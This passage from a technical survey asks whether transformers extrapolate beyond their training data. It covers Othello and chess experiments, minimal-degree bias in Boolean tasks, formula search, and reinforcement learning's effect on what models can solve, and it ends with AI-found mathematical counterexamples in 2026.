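| 105° | 77.9% | 62.9% |
| 120° | 94.1% | 75% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85.4% |

At the transition to full extrapolation in ten dimensions, training already covers about 94% of the sphere, or over 99% when the values are noisy. The additional space the transformer learns to handle is therefore small, although Goddard and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn to handle much more of the space of functions than they trained on.

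The model also succeeded in the band beyond 175°, at least 55° from the nearest training function, so the result is still more than interpolation near a boundary. In three dimensions, the transition again occurred near 120°, where a quarter of the sphere is held out. The angle therefore predicts the transition better than the share held out does.

Below the transition, the models extrapolated over a much larger region, but less accurately. With caps of 45° or more, their errors on the far side of the sphere were lower than those of the closest function in the cap. A 45° cap covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, so this weaker result involves many more unfamiliar functions than the full success at 120°.

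The held-out functions are also closely related to the training functions. If φ is at least 90°, every held-out function is the negative of a training function, because reversing the sign of any held-out vector gives a vector inside the cap. This relation alone is not enough for full extrapolation, since the models trained at 90° did not achieve it.

Success within the class of linear functions does not carry over to other classes. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on linear functions and tested them on quadratic ones. With enough examples, the models made about the same errors as a linear model fitted to those examples by gradient descent. They had learned to find the linear function that best fits the examples, and they did the same with quadratic data, which no linear function fits.

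Larger coefficients can also cause problems, as the earlier experiments with straight lines showed. Goddard and colleagues report perfect results for vectors of length less than 1 when the training cap was at least 45°, but not for longer vectors.

### Othello games with a missing opening

Board games have exact rules, so researchers can check every answer. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, not the board.

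Othello has four possible opening moves. Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of them, C5, from the training data, which cut out a quarter of the game tree. The model's preferred next move was illegal in 0.02% of cases, compared with 0.01% for a model trained on all four openings, so memorised games cannot explain its accuracy.

However, the split is less strict than a missing quarter suggests. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, so each missing game has three counterparts that the training data could include. The model has to learn these symmetries because the move tokens don't encode them. Li and colleagues also point out that different move orders can lead to the same board, so the training games may still reach many of the boards in the missing games.

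Researchers also tested unreachable boards by altering Othello-GPT's internal activity. They trained a second network, called a probe, to read the board from that activity, then changed the activity until the probe read a different board. In 1,000 cases, the new board was one that legal play can never produce. The model's predicted set of legal moves then contained 0.06 errors on average, compared with 2.59 when its original predictions were scored against the new board. The model had evidently learned a way to work out legal moves from a board that works even on boards no game could contain. Because no list of legal moves could have led the model to those boards, this is evidence about its internal procedure rather than about ordinary inputs.

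The low error rates also count only the move the model ranks first. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. That total increased during the game and reached 7.1% near the end, so sampling from the model would produce many more illegal moves than always taking its top-ranked move.

The training data also matter. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that this version sometimes accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board.

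### Chess positions with extra queens

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, made a stricter split by removing boards instead of games. A chess player can promote a pawn to another piece, so a board can contain three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. They removed every such board, around half a percent of about 528 million training positions. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose the move that Stockfish, a leading chess program, rated best. The model's input is the current board, so a different move order cannot bring a removed position back into training.

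| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of board | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with one of the two removed features | 99.6% | 67.7% |

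Only 2% to 3% of the model's moves were illegal on new kinds of board, though that is still worse than its perfect score on familiar ones. In the puzzles with removed features, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king. The model moved the piece in its usual way but failed to account for the pin, which depends on the rest of the board.

Move quality is harder to compare because the tests differ in difficulty. A starting position has several good moves, so disagreeing with Stockfish there isn't necessarily a mistake. The puzzles are a better comparison because each normally has only one good move. The model fully solved 58.8% of the puzzles on familiar boards and 54.7% of those on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros and colleagues did not train a second model on the unfiltered positions, so the effect of novelty on these scores is uncertain.

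In whole games, the model's ability to make legal moves carried over to new variants much better than its ability to choose good ones. Against five weak versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White starts with 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a related program, although 96% of its moves were legal.

### What the successes have in common

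None of these held-out regions was cut off from the training data.

| Held out | Related evidence in the training data |
|---|---|
| The outcome of one XOR pattern | Its effect on later rows |
| A pair of operators | Both operators in the same positions with other partners |
| Linear functions outside a 120° cap | The negative of every held-out function |
| Othello games that open with C5 | Equivalent games from the other openings, and many of the same boards |
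| Chess boards with extra pieces | The moves of every type of piece on other boards |

A procedure that fits the training data can also give the right answers outside it. The rule for how a queen moves still works when there are three queens on the board, and a method for fitting linear functions does not depend on which functions appeared in training. Similarly, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) makes the point that a model may answer correctly by combining two facts it learned separately, even if the training and test inputs do not overlap at all.

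This evidence is necessary but not sufficient for success. The operator models had enough information to solve nearly all the held-out problems, yet solved fewer than half. The training data for the XOR table also determined the missing entry, but most models needed more than 50 passes to find it.

In most of these experiments, the held-out region was also small compared with the training region. It contained one of eight patterns, one of 49 operator pairs, 6% of a sphere or about half a percent of the chess positions. Rule G is the clearest exception, since the model succeeded with three quarters of the patterns hidden. Hiding less probably helps because the remaining data provide more evidence about the hidden region, but Rule G shows that a few visible cases can be enough if the rule connects them closely to the hidden ones.

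The answers were also usually short. The models had to produce a bit, a number or a move, and most of these had appeared in training as answers to other questions. Only the operator experiment required the models to write a new combination of symbols, and accuracy fell by about half in that experiment. Of these tasks, it is the most similar to writing a program from a held-out region, where the model has to construct an entire new tree.

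## What decides the rule a model applies where it has seen nothing?

Training data can rule out a function only by containing an example that the function gets wrong. Suppose one input, x₀, equals 1 in every training example. If f fits the data, so does

f(x) + (1 − x₀) Δ(x)

for any function Δ, because the added term is zero whenever x₀ is 1. At x₀ = −1 the added term is 2Δ(x), which can take any value. Infinitely many functions therefore fit the training data perfectly and disagree outside it. Which of them a model learns depends on preferences built into its architecture, its starting values and its training procedure.

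### The lowest-degree function that fits

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for which function a network learns when its inputs are bits and several functions fit the training data. They train a model on every input outside a held-out region until it makes no errors, then test it inside the region. This setting, which they call generalisation on the unseen, leaves no sampling error, so the test result depends only on the model's inductive bias.

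If each bit is 1 or −1, every function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of different bits. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product. For example, the majority vote of three bits is (x₀ + x₁ + x₂ − x₀x₁x₂)/2, which has degree three.

According to the rule, a network learns the function that fits the training data with the least weight on large products. To compare two functions, one sums the squared weights on products of each size. Starting from the largest size, the function with the smaller total at the first size where the totals differ ranks first. Two different functions can't tie for first place, because their average would also fit the data and would have smaller squared weights.

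### The two-bit example

Suppose the target is x₀x₁, and the two bits are never both −1 in training.

| x₀ | x₁ | Target, x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (unseen) | 1 | −3 |

At least one of the bits x₀ and x₁ is 1 in every training example, so (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) = 0, which expands to x₀x₁ = x₀ + x₁ − 1. The degree-one function x₀ + x₁ − 1 therefore fits the training data as well as the target x₀x₁ does, but it gives −3 instead of 1 at the unseen point x₀ = x₁ = −1.

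Every function of these two bits that fits the three training rows has the form

α x₀x₁ + (1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1),

and its value at the unseen point is 4α − 3. The rule predicts α = 0. Even getting the sign right requires α to be above 0.75.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on this task with 13 irrelevant bits added to the input. Over ten runs, the average weight on x₀x₁ was close to zero. They found the same preference with two other functions, and for one of these they held out half of all possible inputs.

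The rule can be proved for some simpler models. A random-features model mixes many randomly generated functions of the input, and training adjusts only the mixing weights. In a model with d input bits, a product of k bits is only faintly present in each random function, so reproducing it takes mixing weights whose squares sum to order dᵏ. With 15 bits and ignoring constants, that sum is 15 for a single bit and 225 for a product of two. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which avoids products of many bits where possible. The proof applies in the limit of many random functions and many input bits.

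For transformers, the evidence for the rule comes from experiments. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) adds some theory. It shows that transformers can represent functions made of a few small products in a way that tolerates small changes to the parameters, but the result assumes an idealised learner that searches for such solutions.

### Longer parity problems

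The rule also offers an explanation for the failures on parity described earlier. Parity in this notation is the product of all the bits, and Abbe and colleagues measure the length of a problem by its number of −1s, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Suppose training inputs contain at most two −1s, and call that number m. The function

2m² − 4m + 1

gives the correct answers 1, −1 and 1 for m = 0, 1 and 2, and it needs no products of more than two bits. For m = 3 and m = 4 it gives 7 and 17, where the correct answers are −1 and 1. It stays positive for all larger m, so a model that learned it would answer "even" every time and be right about half the time. That is the chance-level accuracy Zhou and colleagues observed. However, their RASP-L conjecture also predicts this failure, so parity cannot decide between the two explanations.

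The preference for low degree can also be useful. Abbe and colleagues trained an ordinary network on inputs with few −1s and gradually added inputs with more. The network learned the parity of 30 bits this way, but failed with up to 100,000 examples in the usual random order.

### Where the rule breaks down

In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four bits, with the first bit always 1 in training. The lowest-degree function that fits this data is the product of the other three. When the transformer received only these four bits, it learned almost the full product instead. When the researchers added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the lower-degree function.

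The type of attention can also matter. In the main experiments, every position in the transformer could use information from every other. Models that generate text use causal attention, which limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention on products of two bits with one bit fixed at 1. In most placements of the two bits, the model still ignored the fixed bit. The largest exception was a model without position vectors. When x₀ was the fixed bit, it learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁, a mix of x₁, which ignores the fixed bit, and the target x₀x₁. Setting x₀ to −1 gives −0.10x₁, while the correct answer is −x₁.

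The rule is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) studies the product of two whole numbers, at least one of which is always 1 in training. The lower-degree function x₁ + x₂ − 1 also fits the training data, but the transformers learned low-degree functions in some experiments and higher-degree ones in others.

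They also give an example in which a random-features model breaks the rule. The target is always 1, the first input is always 1 in training, and each of the other inputs takes at least three values. The lowest-degree solution is the constant 1, but the model learns (2x₁ + 3)/5, which gives 0.2 at x₁ = −1. This happens because training also penalises predictions that vary with the irrelevant inputs, and that penalty can favour a function of higher degree. The rule holds again for random-features models if the numbers are represented as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. The transformers that write programs and formulas receive ordinary real numbers and produce symbols, so the rule does not directly apply to them.

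### A transformer that learned AND

Zhou and colleagues found a Boolean task on which a transformer succeeded, contrary to the rule's prediction. The target is the AND of 20 bits, written here as 0 and 1, so the answer is 1 only if every bit is 1. Half of the training inputs are all ones, and the other half have a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1. In the test inputs, the single 0 is among those last five bits.

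The lowest-degree function ignores bits that never change in training. If a test input had a 0 among its last five bits, the function would treat all five as ones and answer 1. It would therefore be right only on the half of the test inputs with no 0 in those bits, whereas the transformer scored 100% on the whole test.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with program length. A single line of RASP-L can search the input for a 0, and one attention layer can carry out that line. Ignoring the last five bits would make the program longer and would not improve the fit.

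Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input bit matters to the answer. They expect the low-degree preference to return once the input has enough irrelevant bits, as it did with the product of four bits. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from parity, and they do not report the AND experiment with irrelevant bits.

Symmetry may explain both exceptions. Searching for a 0 treats all 20 positions alike, while ignoring the last five requires the model to distinguish them from the rest. Likewise, the product of all four bits treats the bits alike, while the lower-degree function has to single out the first. In the two-bit example, symmetry doesn't favor the target, because x₀ + x₁ − 1 is as symmetric as x₀x₁. When the input includes irrelevant bits, the model has to distinguish positions whichever rule it learns. This explanation fits the results above,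 but it rests on only a handful of tasks.

### Changing the preference with an attention mask

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed the preference by adding a learnable mask to the attention mechanism. The mask holds a number M for each pair of positions, and the model adds

log σ(M), where σ(M) = 1/(1 + e^(−M)),

to the pair's attention score before the softmax. Ma and colleagues start M at 20 for pairs that should interact in the task and at −20 for all others. A value of 20 leaves the score almost unchanged, while −20 cuts the pair's attention weight by a factor of nearly 500 million. Training can then adjust these values.

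The table shows average accuracy on the held-out inputs over five runs.

| Target | Held-out inputs | Lowest-degree function on these inputs | Ordinary transformer | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | Both bits are −1 | −3 instead of 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits | The first two bits are −1 | Wrong sign for half of them | 60% | 100% |
| Sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits | The first three bits are −1 | 8 too high | 4% | 99% |

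The ordinary transformers did not follow the rule exactly. Their average squared error on the two-bit task was 1.41. If the test covered the four combinations equally often, this implies an output of about −1.4 at the unseen point, which has the wrong sign but is well short of −3.

The content of the mask mattered, since masks that started with random values or zeros left accuracy on the two-bit task at 0%. The mask's starting values also had to be large. With values of 5 and −5, accuracy was still 0%, and with 10 and −10 it averaged 59% and varied widely between runs. Ma and colleagues also put the same pattern into the starting values of the parameters that normally compute the attention scores, but training soon erased it and accuracy stayed at 0%.

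On a fourth task, a weighted sum of three two-bit products, the mask lowered the squared error on held-out inputs from 15.0 to 5.4. That is still worse than always answering 0, which would give an error of about 4.8.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an "oracle assumption", because somebody has to know in advance which bits should interact. The two-bit task shows why this knowledge matters. If the true function were x₀ + x₁ − 1, the training data and the masked model would be exactly the same. The model would still answer about 1 at the unseen point, but the correct answer would be −3. The mask replaces the model's preference with one that suits the original target, but no preference can be right for both functions.

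In a separate experiment, the mask helped models learn arithmetic from few examples. After training on 0.4% of all pairs of three-digit numbers, a transformer added 60% of the remaining pairs correctly with the mask and 1% without it. The training pairs were a random sample, so this experiment tests generalization to unseen pairs rather than to a held-out region.

### Why a hidden XOR entry was recoverable

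The failure on two bits seems to conflict with the success of Gray's transformers on XOR. When bits are written as 1 and −1, XOR is multiplication, and Gray's rule is the product of three bits. If one of the eight patterns is hidden, the lowest-degree function that fits the other seven gives −7 times the correct answer on the hidden one. A model trained on single updates would therefore get every hidden pattern wrong if it learned the lowest-degree function.

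But Gray trained the models on four consecutive updates, so wrong values for hidden cells produced errors in later rows. The low-degree function therefore doesn't fit Gray's training data, although x₀ + x₁ − 1 fits the two-bit data perfectly. Because of this difference in the data, the models in the two experiments may have learned different rules despite having the same bias toward low-degree functions.

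### Do models fit a surface around their training examples?

Voigt and colleagues suggest that their program-writing transformers interpolate between nearby training examples instead of composing programs from first principles. They call this "fuzzy behavioral retrieval" and say that success may depend at least partly on proximity to the training data. If this is right, a model should do worse as test items get farther from the training data, and it should fail where the nearest examples are misleading.

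The Boolean tasks allow a simple test of the second prediction. The table compares the transformers with the lowest-degree function and with a method that copies the answer of the nearest training input.

| Held-out inputs | Nearest training input | Lowest-degree function | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits, both −1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Product of four bits, with the fixed bit changed and no irrelevant bits | Wrong | Wrong | Nearly right |
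| The same product with irrelevant bits added | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| AND, with a 0 among the last five bits | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Hidden XOR pattern, with four updates | Wrong | Does not fit the training data | Right in most of the longer runs |

In the AND task, for example, a test input with one 0 differs from the all-ones input in one bit and from every other training input in two. Its nearest neighbour therefore has the answer 1, but the transformer correctly answered 0.

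The failures fit both explanations. In the two-bit task, the lowest-degree function is itself a surface, the flat plane through the three training points. The successes count against the surface explanation, at least when distance means the number of differing bits. The explanation might fit them better if distance were measured in the model's internal representation. If that representation recorded only whether the input contains a 0, the AND test inputs would be indistinguishable from training inputs. But researchers would have to specify the representation before the test, since otherwise they could explain any success by calling the input nearby.

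The evidence from programs is also mixed. The hypothesis fits the findings that solved programs have shorter distances and that scores drop outside the syntactic boundary. The equal scores on the two sides of the behavioural boundary count against it but do not refute it, since a difference in difficulty could be hiding a drop. The copying that Sato and Sato observed fits the hypothesis well, because a model that retrieves familiar formulas will mostly write familiar formulas.

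Voigt and colleagues extend the idea to large language models, whose training data are so vast that almost any benchmark problem may have a close neighbour in them. They have not measured these distances, so this is speculation.

### Can a single pass choose the last token of a formula?

Sato and Sato propose a different explanation, based on what a transformer can compute rather than which rules it tends to learn. They consider a model given some data and a formula that is missing only its last token. The model has to choose the variable or constant that makes the formula best fit the data. To do this, it must work out the value of everything before that token, even though choosing the last token looks like the easiest step in writing a formula.

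Their proof turns logical formulas into arithmetic ones. It uses two data points:

| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

At both points x₁ × x₂ is 0 and x₁ − x₂ is 1, so these expressions can stand for "false" and "true". Multiplication then acts as AND, and subtracting from 1 acts as NOT, which is enough to express any logical formula. The incomplete formula is this expression plus one missing token. If the expression is 0, the missing token must be x₁, because x₁ equals y at both points. If the expression is 1, the token must be x₂, because 1 + x₂ equals y. For example, "true AND false" becomes

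(x₁ − x₂) × (x₁ × x₂) + ?,

where the first part is 0 and the answer is x₁. Choosing the last token correctly therefore reveals whether the logical formula is true.

Evaluating logical formulas of any length is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth, provided that the network's width grows at most polynomially with the input length and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most researchers believe, no such transformer can always choose the right last token once formulas are long enough. The question was still open in February 2026, when Sato and Sato released their paper.

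The theorem predicts errors on some sufficiently long formulas, whether or not they lie in the training region, so it cannot by itself explain why scores fall at a boundary between regions with formulas of similar length. It also sets no limit for any particular length, so it does not show that the short formulas in Sato and Sato's experiments were too hard. The copying in those experiments is compatible with the theorem but does not follow from it.

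The computational graphs described earlier fit the theorem's general picture better, because transformers solved larger graphs when they wrote out each calculation. Writing out steps gives a model many passes instead of one, and the theorem does not apply to a model that can evaluate parts of a formula in writing before choosing the last token.

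## Can sampling, reinforcement learning or search take a model beyond its training region?

Even a generator that guesses at random can find new structures if a checker recognises correct answers. Nineteen random draws from the nineteen-expression universe have about a 64% chance of including a particular tree, without any training. When a system combines a network with a search procedure and a checker, the network's own contribution is the number of tries it saves.

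Most of the experiments described so far measured what a network produces in one or a few attempts. Researchers can also choose among many attempts, train the network on its successful ones, or build new attempts from old ones.

### Searching for a formula at test time

Sato and Sato observed this copying in the output of a beam search that kept five candidates. They then tried three ways of using more computation on the same 150 formulas.

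The simplest method widened the beam to 150 candidates and kept the one that fitted the data best. This gives the network no new information, so the researchers expected it to copy as much as before.

The second was TPSR, the tree search mentioned earlier. It takes the network's three highest-ranked tokens, has the network complete the formula from each, and scores the results by fit, with a small bonus for short formulas. It then explores the better branches further.

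The third, their own method, is NSR-gvs, which gives the network pieces of formulas as hints. During training, the pieces come from the correct formula. At test time the correct formula is unknown, so the system takes pieces from its own earlier answers. It scores each piece by the average R² of the answers that contained it, then puts the best pieces and a few random ones into the next prompt. It repeats this for 30 rounds with five candidates each.

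| Strategy | New structure, R² above 0.99 | New structure, lower R² | Copied structure, R² above 0.99 | Copied structure, lower R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 5 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 17.6% | 79.5% |
| Beam of 150 | 6.3% | 3.8% | 26.3% | 63.6% |
| Tree search | 0.5% | 27.2% | 14.7% | 57.7% |
| Verified pieces | 8.7% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 41.4% |
| Verified pieces with tree search | 12.8% | 44.3% | 23.5% | 19.5% |

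Tree search produced new structures almost ten times as often as the narrow beam, but fewer than 2% of them fitted the data well. The wide beam produced far fewer new structures, but over 60% of them fitted well. Some good new formulas must therefore have been among the network's candidates already, but ranked too low for a beam of five to keep.

The wide beam and the verified pieces both used 150 candidates per formula. With verified pieces, about 39 of roughly 450 answers were both new and accurate, compared with 28 for the wide beam, a small difference. The wide beam had more accurate answers overall. Combining verified pieces with tree search gave the best results, but it took two to five hours per formula instead of under a minute, so Sato and Sato could run it only once.

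Even when given correct pieces of the true formula as hints, another model, NSRwH, usually failed to assemble them into a good answer. About 27% of its answers had new structures, but only 9% of all its answers fitted well, half the rate of the narrow beam without hints.

Sato and Sato also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method will very probably find a nearly optimal formula. However, the number of formulas it may need to check grows in proportion to the size of the class. Checking every formula in the class would take about as long, so the theorem does not show that the network saves any checks.

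Ousherovitch and Wang treat a new task as a known task followed by a known step, and search for that pair at test time. Given a few examples of the new task, their system proposes several pairs and keeps the one that best fits the examples. The method needs no outside grader, but it works only if a known step connects the new task to a known one.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the correct answers more probable. A common method, GRPO, weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so correct answers get a weight of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling.

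If all 16 answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have a correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training rarely gets past the base model's limits because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no training signal.

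*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

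For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training only makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On one set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model could not. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's reasoning, but this comparison used only two problems.

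Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' lead when models get many attempts. The answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. A model whose wrong answers vary more is more likely to guess correctly by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, at least one chain of reasoning was correct. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible, so luck cannot be the whole explanation.

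### Two meanings of "support"

Earlier, "support" meant the structures that a model's training distribution can produce, but in this debate it means the answers the model itself can produce. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, strictly speaking, training cannot add an answer to this support, because sampling without a cutoff can already produce any sequence.

Greedy decoding limits which sequences a transformer can produce. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a transformer can distinguish only finitely many prompts of a given length. If it can distinguish a million prompts, greedy decoding can produce at most a million outputs. With ten possible tokens there are ten million sequences of length seven, so at least 90% of them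 are unreachable. Meyer and colleagues write that no inference strategy can produce such sequences, but their result for sampling shows only that no prompt can give any of them a probability above 50%. Sampling with a checker can still find them.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore define "empirical support" as the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in n attempts. If the chance of success per attempt is s, a question enters this set with probability

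1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

A model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 per sample has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 8,192 independent samples. If it fails on all 8,192, its success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level.

They tested ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. The second version of ProRL and its base model compared as follows on 3,404 questions.

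| Which model succeeded at least once | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a rare success may appear in one set of attempts and not another. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common, and here the losses were more than three times as common.

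Training can still help a lot. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt and the base model solved 12%, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Few users would make 2,048 attempts, and without a checker they would not know which answer to keep.

These results do not settle whether a model can leave its training region. Suppose a model trained on eighteen of the nineteen expressions writes the missing one in 2% of its samples, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning has added nothing, because the base model could already write the expression. But the base model had already produced something new, since that expression was not in its training data.

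### Problems that the base model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, provide the clearest case against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured tape. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given colour pattern. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

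Training stalled when Sun, Cao and colleagues rewarded only fully correct programs from the start, so they first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Fully correct programs remained very rare, but the model's programs came closer to being correct. The researchers then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct, and then the success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a correct program in about half the steps.

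The base model's true success rate may not have been zero. No successes in 12,800 attempts is consistent with an average rate of up to about 1 in 4,300, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues sometimes allowed more than 16,000 attempts on a single question. Defenders of the sharpening view could therefore say that the base model could already produce the solutions. But if they can always defend that claim by allowing more attempts, it is of little use for judging what training achieves in practice. The model received no example solutions, so it found programs in a newly invented language through partial credit and its own attempts.

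The same research group found much less transfer to new kinds of problem. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 mathematical problems at a time and tested it in three ways.

| Test | Example | Typical result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems of the same type | Logic puzzles at a higher level | Up 53 points |
| Two trained skills combined | Common divisors and roots of polynomials | Little or no gain |
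| Same topic, but the familiar method fails | Equations that need an unusual substitution | Accuracy near zero |

On one set of matrix problems that required an unfamiliar method, the model's accuracy started at 70% and fell by 30 points after training on the usual method. These splits exclude the test problems only from the reinforcement learning data. The base model's original training data may well have included both the combined skills and the unusual methods, so the failures don't necessarily involve unseen structures. They also come from a small model and a short training run.

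Larger runs suggest that both sides are partly right. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. Training first let the model solve new problems, then made it solve them more reliably. The paper calls pretraining knowledge a "rigid upper bound", but none of its experiments removed a concept from the pretraining data to test whether the model could rediscover it.

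*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model solved only after training. The base model could solve all of them within 64 samples, but it already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so these problems were not near the limit of its abilities. The paper also finds that longer training modestly improves reasoning, though learning the expected answer format has a much larger effect.

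Training on solutions from another source is a more direct way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with written solutions. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt and written solutions scored 36%. With 256 attempts, reinforcement learning scored 55% and written solutions scored 67%, while the model without either kind of training scored 63%. Written solutions can contain steps that the model would hardly ever produce itself, and training on them brings those steps inside its training region.

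### How evolutionary search builds on partial successes

Evolutionary search can build new structures without changing a network. In genetic programming, as Sato and Sato describe it, a program starts with random formulas, combines or mutates them, discards those that fit badly, and repeats the process with the rest.

Suppose the pool contains x × x and sin x. Replacing one x in the product with sin x gives (sin x) × x, which combines sin with ×. A network trained without this combination may give it a very low probability, but the edit is no harder to make than any other. If the new formula fits better when checked, it stays in the pool, and later edits can start from it.

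This can take far fewer attempts. Suppose every formula has 100 possible edits and the target is six edits away. Trying all sequences of six edits would take 100⁶, or a trillion, attempts. If each correct edit improves the score, the search can find them one at a time in at most 600 attempts. Partial credit helped on the Manufactoria puzzles for the same reason. But if only the finished formula scores better, the pool doesn't help guide the search.

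A language model can suggest the edits. Sato and Sato describe a method by Grayeli and colleagues in which a language model looks for features that successful formulas share, then uses these "concepts" to guide further evolution. The model's knowledge can make good edits more likely, and the checker rejects edits that only look plausible. Some edits should still be random, because a model that suggests only familiar edits would keep the search close to its training data.

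If developers later train a network on the pool, the network's training region grows. *Ring-Zero* includes such a step, fine-tuning the original model on selected answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning. A structure that was new when the search found it is then part of the training data. Any claim that a system has left its training region must therefore specify the network and the training data.

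### New mathematical objects in 2026

In 2026, AI systems constructed several mathematical objects that nobody had known. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Here it is 1 everywhere, and the map has the polynomial inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y). The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is a non-zero constant. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

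The second object settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator maps vectors to vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the operator keeps all of its vectors inside it. On a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. For decades mathematicians did not know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space also has a closed one. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) describes a five-page paper, signed by Anthropic's model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

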